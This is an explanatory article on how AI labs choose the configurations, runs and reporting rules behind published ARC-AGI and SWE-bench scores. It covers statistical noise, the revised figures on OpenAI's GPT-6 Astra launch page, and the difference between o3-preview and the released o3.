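# How AI labs produce, report and compare ARC-AGI and SWE-bench scores

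## What do ARC-AGI and SWE-bench test, and why might their scores mislead?

ARC-AGI and SWE-bench are benchmarks, sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that developers use to measure and compare AI systems. ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles and, in its newest version, small video games. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software, which a model has to resolve by changing the code. When an AI lab announces a new model, it usually publishes a launch table, which compares the model's scores on such tests with its rivals' scores.

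A score in a launch table comes from one version of a model, run with a particular compute limit and particular software, on tasks that may have been in its training data. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between two competing models' scores.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. He proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he wanted a test on which prior study would not help. In 2024, he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that now maintains the series.

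According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of grids, with each grid at most 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains several green outlines, and in each second grid the closed outlines are filled with yellow while those with a gap stay empty. The rule is to fill closed shapes, and the new grid has outlines of other sizes in other places. Solving this task requires only basic notions such as "object" and "inside", not language or facts about the world.

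ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format of the first version but uses more complex rules. A task may require several steps in sequence, or the solver may have to infer what symbols in a grid mean. People spend about 300 seconds on a task on average, compared with about 30 seconds in the first version.

ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for five years as models grew larger. According to ARC Prize, more training data and more training did little to raise them. Test-time compute, the computing a model uses while answering rather than during training, finally raised them in late 2024. OpenAI's o1 and o3 worked through long chains of reasoning before answering, and scored higher as a result. Since then, interpreting any ARC-AGI score has required knowing how much computing the model had for each puzzle.

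### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The legal actions vary by game: up to five keys, an undo, and in some games a click on a chosen cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for an AI system opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and the rest explains only how to reply. The games have four-character codes for names so that a title cannot give away the goal.

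A player therefore has to try actions and watch what happens. One key might move a block, and a certain cell might open a gap in a wall. Each new level is harder and builds on what the player learned in earlier ones. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. If *h* is the baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took to complete it, then

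level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

and a level that the agent does not complete scores zero. Say the baseline is 12 actions and the agent takes 16. The ratio is 0.75, and its square is 0.5625, so the level earns about 56%. At 24 actions, twice the baseline, it earns 25%. Squaring is a deliberate penalty for blundering about: a plain ratio would still pay half marks for twice the human effort. ARC Prize also stops an official run on a level once the agent has used five times the baseline, so the least a completed level can earn is 4%.

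The 1.15 cap limits the credit an agent gets for playing better than people do. The paper's formula applies this cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. However, the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum score for a level. The discrepancy only affects levels on which the agent beats the baseline.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1, scores 56.25% on level 2 and 25% on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5625 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or about 19%, although it finished three of the five levels. Matching the baseline on all three would have earned 40%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

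RHAE counts only actions that reach the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't affect the score, so an agent that thinks for an hour before each move can get full marks. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores instead count solved tasks, so 60% on either one isn't comparable to 60% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Which humans set the baseline?

The *h* in the formula has changed since launch. In March 2026 it was based on the second-best of ten first-time players, as the news site The Decoder reported at the time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) says that on April 14 the basis became the median player on each level, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%.

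ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the scoring change. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way to know, so a baseline set near the top of the field rewarded luck. The old cap also gave no extra credit for beating the baseline, so a player who beat it easily on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize puts the net effect of the change at about half a percentage point for both people and machines. That is small compared with the scores of late 2026, but about as large as the best score at release, which was 0.50% by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

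The median covers only people who completed the level, and when their number is even, the rule takes the slower of the middle two. Very few people complete the hard levels. In one public game, bp35, fourteen people played and two finished the last level, so the slower of those two is the human standard for it. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means the typical successful player, not the typical person. Similarly, ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two members of the public, out of a panel of about ten, beat each game.

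The human baseline for the older puzzles is also ambiguous. The leaderboard lists humans at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from the benchmark's technical report that the figure should be about 53%. The post contrasts this with the 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which a single person scored on 100 tasks. Whether a model has passed the human level can therefore depend on how that level is defined.

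### Fixing real software

SWE-bench's tasks are much closer to paid work than ARC-AGI's. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a code change that a programmer submits for a project's maintainers to accept. The researchers kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a written issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

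For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's full code, called the repository, as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words and the code 438,000 lines. The model has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The model does not see the tests or the gold patch, the human-written change that originally fixed the issue.

Grading software applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second group, the regression tests, passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups. No person reviews the code, so a poorly written patch gets full credit if it passes. There is no partial credit, even for a sensible patch that fails only one test.

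OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a straightforward example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) and includes the few lines of code needed to reproduce it. The hidden test calls the function on that same expression and checks the result, so anyone who fixes the bug will pass.

Many tasks were not this well designed. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to have 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct solution. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks.

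The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o roughly doubled, from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified, using the best open-source software then available for running it on each. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the removal of impossible tasks, and points out that success rates rose within each band of difficulty, which would not happen if the new set just had more easy tasks. Verified's tasks are still easy by professional standards. The developers who reviewed them estimated that fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, and *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

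Deng and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder. They excluded small edits, and the average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files, against 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original set. To keep the larger tasks fair they added a list of requirements to each, along with the names of any functions or classes that the tests expect. Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

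- 731 public tasks, which anyone can download and to which a "SWE-bench Pro" score in a launch table usually refers
- 858 held-out tasks from other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps back to check later whether models have become suspiciously good at the public ones
- 276 commercial tasks from the private code of start-ups, for which Scale AI publishes scores but not the code

A model's score can differ widely between the public and commercial tasks. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Familiarity with public code could also make scores higher on the public tasks, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the two scores alone.

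All three sets are still in use, so "a SWE-bench score" could refer to any of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores, and it recommended Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after judging about 30% of the public Pro tasks to be broken.

### What else goes into the number

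A language model alone only turns text into more text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Papers on SWE-bench often call this a scaffold. The first SWE-bench experiments used almost no harness. A keyword search picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single attempt. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in October 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks this way, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the gold patch changes.

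Better harnesses brought much larger gains. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one, according to the August 2024 leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize runs two harnesses of its own, the Standard and the Provider Adapter, and reports their results separately.

The model's name also may not identify the exact version tested. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and the lab saves them at intervals as checkpoints. The checkpoint a lab tests may not be the one it later sells. A preview model is a version the lab tests or announces before the public release.

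Most current models also have a reasoning effort setting, such as low, high or max, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers and therefore how much test-time compute it uses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives one model's results at every setting. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at max. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort, so more thinking does not always help. A lab could have reported any of these scores in a launch table that gave only the model's name.

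Scores can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its issues and fixes are on public websites from which labs collect training text. ARC Prize guards against it by dividing its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set, while the semi-private set is hidden and shared with model providers only during official tests. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires those providers to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some leakage over time is possible, which is why the set is called only "semi-private". The fully private set is used for the foundation's prize competition. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games.

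Scores on the public and hidden games are not directly comparable, because the games are different. The foundation's April 2026 paper describes the public games as materially easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

### Who relies on the scores

Companies that buy coding tools use these scores to draw up shortlists. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) argues that purchasing decisions across the industry had relied on SWE-bench Pro, though Hyrax is itself a vendor with an interest in the subject. Investors look at the same launch tables for signs of which lab is ahead. Forecasters extend the trends, which can be steep. By OpenAI's count in July 2026, the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The scores also inform safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as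 one of its tests of whether a model's autonomy had reached the level rated medium in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on severe risks. A buyer loses money when a score is too high, but the more serious error for a safety team is a score that is too low, because the team may then miss a dangerous ability.

### Goodhart's law

When people act on a number, others have a reason to push it up. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about attempts to control the money supply, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start using it for control. The broader version commonly known as Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

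That covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. In all four, someone cares about a goal they cannot observe directly and relies on a measure that has so far correlated with it. With school exams, for example, the goal is learning and the measure is marks.

The regressional variant arises because people who select the top scorer on an imperfect measure are partly selecting for luck. The pupil who comes first out of a thousand in an exam is probably very able and probably also had a good day, and will tend to do a little worse on a second exam. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable whenever the measure is imperfect. It applies to a lab that tries twenty configurations and publishes the best result, even if the lab doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

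In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range of scores fails at the extremes. On a mathematics exam, a higher mark between 40 and 80 mostly reflects greater knowledge of mathematics, but the difference between 97 and 99 may depend on how a candidate read one badly worded question. A coding benchmark with faulty tasks has the same problem near its maximum score, where those tasks account for most of the remaining points.

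In the causal variant, an intervention changes the measure but affects the goal less, or not at all. In the crudest case, a teacher alters pupils' marks. A teacher who instead trains pupils in exam technique will raise their marks on two tests, and marks on one will then probably predict marks on the other less well than before.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with different aims. If a ministry pays schools by results and a school gets the questions in advance, the ministry's measure fails because the school wanted the money rather than the learning. The category depends on who relies on the measure. A teacher altering marks is a causal case if only the teacher uses them, and an adversarial case if the ministry does. AI benchmarks can fit the adversarial variant because buyers or regulators rely on the scores and labs have products to sell.

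The variants often occur together, and only the adversarial one requires someone to have worked against the person relying on the score. A published score can therefore overstate a model's ability even when the lab has been careful and honest, so an inflated score is not proof that anyone gamed it.

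## How does a lab turn a model into a published score?

Before a lab can publish a score, its staff have to choose a checkpoint, a set of tasks, a prompt, a harness and a reasoning effort. They also decide which tools and limits apply, how many attempts each task gets, how to treat unfinished tasks, who grades the answers and, if there were several runs, which one to publish. Few of these choices have a single right answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 3, 2026 announcement of the model, has 17 footnotes, and most of them record choices like these.

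### The model, the tasks and the prompt

Late in development, a lab usually has several candidate checkpoints, each a little better at different things. The lab gets a higher score on a benchmark by testing the candidate that suits it. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two final candidates for the same model, Aya-Vision-32B, in Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. One candidate was rated 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models in between.

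Safeguards also differ between versions, and a version that refuses fewer requests tends to score higher on a security test. For ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI lists scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable that come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

The lab then chooses the tasks. A subset can move a score either way, depending on which tasks are dropped. A repaired version of a benchmark tends to raise the score, because faulty tests reject correct work. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on jobs done by typing commands. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents (models paired with a harness) rose by up to 12 points. The ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958), but scores from the old version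 are not comparable with scores from the new one.

A prompt can raise a score by telling the model what the graders value. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message advising it to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions. The company says it did not optimise the wording for the benchmark and that the message resembles one in Codex, its coding product.

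A prompt can also limit a model's performance. In June 2026, ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied to ARC-AGI-3 with only an action, without writing out any reasoning. The original prompt only implied that the model would see its own text again on later turns. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation rewrote the prompt to make this explicit, but did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different prompts.

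### Harness, tools, effort and limits

The harness can change a score by tens of percentage points. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 result was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) acknowledges that benchmarks also measure "less visible choices about API settings, harness design, and prompting" (an API is the interface through which other software calls a model).

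Tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter usually raise scores, sometimes by letting the model look up the answer. Cursor, a company that sells coding tools and has its own benchmark, reran SWE-bench Multilingual without general internet access or the projects' version histories. Scores differed from the standard ones by 9.1 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, but by under 1 point for the older Opus 4.6. ARC Prize turns off code execution and web search by default.

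More reasoning effort usually raises scores, though Astra's Standard-harness results showed an exception. OpenAI states on its launch page that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Two scores in the same column may therefore come from different effort settings, and a customer who uses one setting might not get both. Testers can't always control the effort. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that some agent tools set a fixed effort level or adjust it themselves.

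Looser limits on time, turns, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or money tend to raise scores because they give a model more chances to finish. OpenAI dropped ExploitGym's six-hour limit for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but says this made little difference because both models are fast. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but the foundation evidently did not apply that cap to the Astra runs it published in September 2026, which cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

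The score also depends on the computer the model works on. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

This gap had two causes. Under the strictest limit, a brief spike in memory use could kill a program, and 5.8% of tasks failed from such errors. Tripling the allowance cut the errors to 2.1% but did not clearly raise the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. With still more resources, the model could install large software packages and run heavy test suites, and its score rose by almost 4 points. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's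 method to reset the limits in version 4.0.

### Attempts, unfinished tasks and grading

A single-attempt score gives the model one try at each task. Counting a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds can only raise the score. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Averaging several single attempts instead makes a score steadier without raising it.

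Some attempts end without an answer because the computer crashes, the connection times out or the model refuses. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks and its attempts at 20 others crash. If the lab counts the crashes as failures, the score is 80%. If it leaves those tasks out of the total, the score is 400/480, or 83.3%. If it reruns them and the model solves 16, the score is 83.2%.

Evaluators differ in how they handle unfinished tests and refused questions. In June 2026, ARC Prize published no ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.8 at max effort because timeouts had kept the model from finishing, and it explained this beside the other results. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. On the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, OpenAI substituted answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Fable 5.1 refused, so the score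 listed for Fable 5.1 is partly based on Opus 5's answers.

The grader can also affect a score. SWE-bench relies on software tests, but HealthBench Professional needs a judge for written answers, and a lenient judge gives higher scores than a strict one. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge. Labs sometimes change the grading too. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) used modified tasks and grading, while OpenAI used the official settings for Claude.

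When there are several runs, someone has to choose which result to publish. Scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard are generally averages over repeated runs, according to Epoch AI. ARC Prize makes a single run. OpenAI's launch page gives the highest score across effort settings, which biases the result upward in a way that averaging or using a single run does not.

### How much of a score is luck?

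Even when a lab has fixed every choice, a score is partly luck. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its makers could have written, and another equally good sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this uncertainty. If a model solves a share *s* of *n* independent tasks, then

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

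and a range of about two standard errors either side of the score should contain the model's true success rate 95% of the time. The true rate here means its average over the whole imaginary pool of tasks.

If a model solves 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so its true rate could plausibly be from 76.5% to 83.5%. Scores on smaller benchmarks are less precise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, which has a standard error of about 4.3 points and a plausible range of 67% to 84%.

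Running a model again on the same tasks produces a smaller variation, because only the model's answers can change. Suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100. It will solve 400 on average, or 80%. Only the 100 uncertain tasks make the total vary, so its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point.

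The standard error of 1.8 points already includes this 1 point of run-to-run noise. The choice of tasks contributes about 1.5 points, and the two combine as squares (1² + 1.5² ≈ 1.8²). Averaging over several runs reduces the run-to-run noise, but only adding tasks reduces the error from task choice.

Real agents also get consistent results on some tasks and varying results on others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1, with the same setup, on a coding benchmark with 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

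*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified. It covers 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is), with ten runs of each. The standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 points for the steadiest combination and 6.0 for the least steady.

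Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't make it repeat itself exactly, though in theory it should. One reason is that tiny rounding differences arise when many processors share the work. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B had to change how a web framework divides results into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file it assumed was relevant and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 113 of 980 web development tasks passed in one run at temperature zero and failed in another.

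Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being measured. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same harness. Averaging repeated runs avoids this problem but gets expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

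Run-to-run noise matters more when we compare two models on the same test. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so comparing the models task by task cancels out much of the noise from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that run-to-run noise typically makes up most of what remains. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of a single score. For two models near 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could be chance.

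### Choosing the best run

Averaging repeated runs makes a published score more reliable, but publishing only the highest run makes it too high on average. If the scores of equally good runs follow a normal distribution around the model's true average on those tasks, the highest of six will be, on average, 1.27 run-to-run standard deviations above that true average. The expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

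With 1 point of run-to-run noise, reporting the best of six runs would give the 80% model a score of about 81.3%. With the 1.5 points typical of the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the gain would be 1.9 points. The 1.8-point standard error does not apply here, because all six runs use the same tasks and so share any luck in how those tasks were selected.

The ten-run data fit this calculation well. One combination using Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the best of its ten runs should have been about 2.8 points above the average. It was 25.2%, or 2.9 points above. Singh and colleagues also saw the effect on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, when they entered the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B under two names. The two copies were rated 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

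Choosing the best run differs from best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several answers to each task and submits one. Customers can also benefit from best-of-n selection if they pay for the extra answers, but they can't count on repeating a lucky run.

The runs a lab chooses among usually differ, for example in effort, prompt or harness, so the highest-scoring run may have had both a better setup and better luck. The lab can remove the bias from picking a lucky run by running the winning setup once more and publishing the new score, whatever it is.

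### The GPT-6 Astra launch

The late changes to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra are unusually well documented. OpenAI sent journalists a draft in advance. On September 3, 2026, it published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon. OpenAI said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the page, but that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in a *Fortune* article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

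The ARC-AGI-3 score changed before publication, from 98.6% in the press draft to 99.9% on the live page. ARC Prize's results for the Provider Adapter harness include both scores, 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so the change fits OpenAI's rule of reporting the highest score at any effort. Astra's scores at the six settings ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so the higher score may reflect a better setting or just a luckier run.

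The other changes came after the page first went live. The last column below shows the page as it stood on September 5.

| Figure | First archived copy | Changed to | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
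| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Several of the changes made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) halved, and its lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, grew from about 10 points to 20. Most of the FrontierMath percentages match a test of 41 problems (36 solved is 87.8%, and 32 is 78.0%), so Fable 5.1 probably solved only four fewer problems than before.

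Other changes did not favour Astra. Both Claude models gained on HealthBench Professional, and a higher ExploitBench score for Sol, Astra's predecessor, made Astra's improvement look smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* still described the changes as mostly favouring Astra. That was fair on launch day, but by September 5 OpenAI had reversed the hallucination, mathematics and ExploitBench changes. The remaining changes had added 0.2 points for Astra, 1.5 for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 5.

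OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, said that a lab can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". The industry calls this benchmaxxing. Reuel and Hardy also complained that Astra's system card gives hardly any detail about the hallucination test, such as how many items it has.

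Without that number, it's hard to judge OpenAI's explanation. On a test of 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall to 2% could be noise. On 5,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, so noise would be unlikely to explain the fall. The rates for Astra and Sol also fell and returned together, which suggests a change to the items or the grading rather than chance variation in one model's results.

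Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the revisions. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, the configuration, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a number. OpenAI did so only in part. It told Forlini that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote on the September 5 page, it attributed the restored 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and said that Sol had scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The page included no explanation of the changes to the hallucination rates.

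## Why can a preview model outscore the version that is released?

A preview model may be larger than the released version, and it may get more test-time compute than any customer can buy. The lab may also have trained it on a benchmark's practice tasks, or picked it from many candidates because it scored highest. OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case, because ARC Prize tested both the preview and the released model on the same hidden puzzles.

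### o3-preview in December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on December 20, 2024, four months before it released a model under that name. ARC Prize had tested the earlier model, now known as o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It scored 75.7% in one setup and 87.5% in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. François Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, called o3-preview's result "a genuine breakthrough".

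The two setups differed in how many times the model attempted each puzzle from the same prompt. The lighter setup used six attempts, called samples, and the heavier one used 1,024. OpenAI did not explain how it turned the samples into an answer. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that she understood the system to submit the most common answer. That would make it best-of-n selection by vote.

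Voting works when a model's correct answers match and its wrong answers vary. Suppose the model draws the correct grid in 30% of samples and no particular wrong grid in more than 10%. With six samples, the correct grid may turn up only once and tie with five different wrong ones. With 1,024 samples, it will turn up about 300 times and win easily. But if one wrong grid is more common than the correct one, extra samples make the vote more likely to choose a wrong grid.

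ARC Prize's token counts suggest that the heavier setup made more attempts, not longer ones. The model used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 puzzles in the lighter setup and 5.7 billion in the heavier one, but averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample in both. The heavier setup produced about 43 million words per puzzle. *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*, from Tom's Guide, quotes a post that compares this volume to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Using about 172 times the compute cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

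OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or 300 of 400 practice puzzles. ARC Prize said at the time that it had not tested a version without this training.

### The released o3

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize tested the new model and published the results six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the same semi-private set, and 1.9% and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

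The medium-effort run's score of 53% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain why it scored almost 23 points lower than the preview's lighter setup. Missing answers don't explain the gap either. The run returned answers to 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

At high effort, o3 answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because the other requests timed out or got no response. It got 82% of those right, which looks close to the preview's best score. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the 37 puzzles were not a representative sample. Answers that arrived early were more often correct than those that took longer, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models using less compute failed.

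An accuracy of 82% on 37 puzzles means about 30 correct answers. The score on the full set would be 30% if o3 had failed all the missing puzzles and 93% if it had solved them all. Such a partial score can be misleading. At high effort, o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, got 89% of its answers right, but it had answered only 29 puzzles. Its medium-effort score was 42%.

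Other testers have had similar trouble with newly released models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 21 mathematics problems, out of 290, that Epoch marked wrong for a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because the connection kept failing, even after at least ten retries. A later rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro went smoothly. A released model's first scores may therefore be slightly too low for reasons unrelated to its ability.

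### What explains the gap?

ARC Prize lists five differences between the two models, based on what OpenAI told it:

| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version tested in December 2024 | A different model |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Test-time compute | Up to 1,024 samples per puzzle | The preview's level is not available |
| Training on ARC-AGI-1 | 75% of the public training set | No direct training, but some indirect exposure is likely |
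| Product tuning | Not described | Tuned for chat and other products |

OpenAI also said the released model was smaller and had a different architecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published an ablation, an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the others fixed. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of the five differences contributed to the gap.

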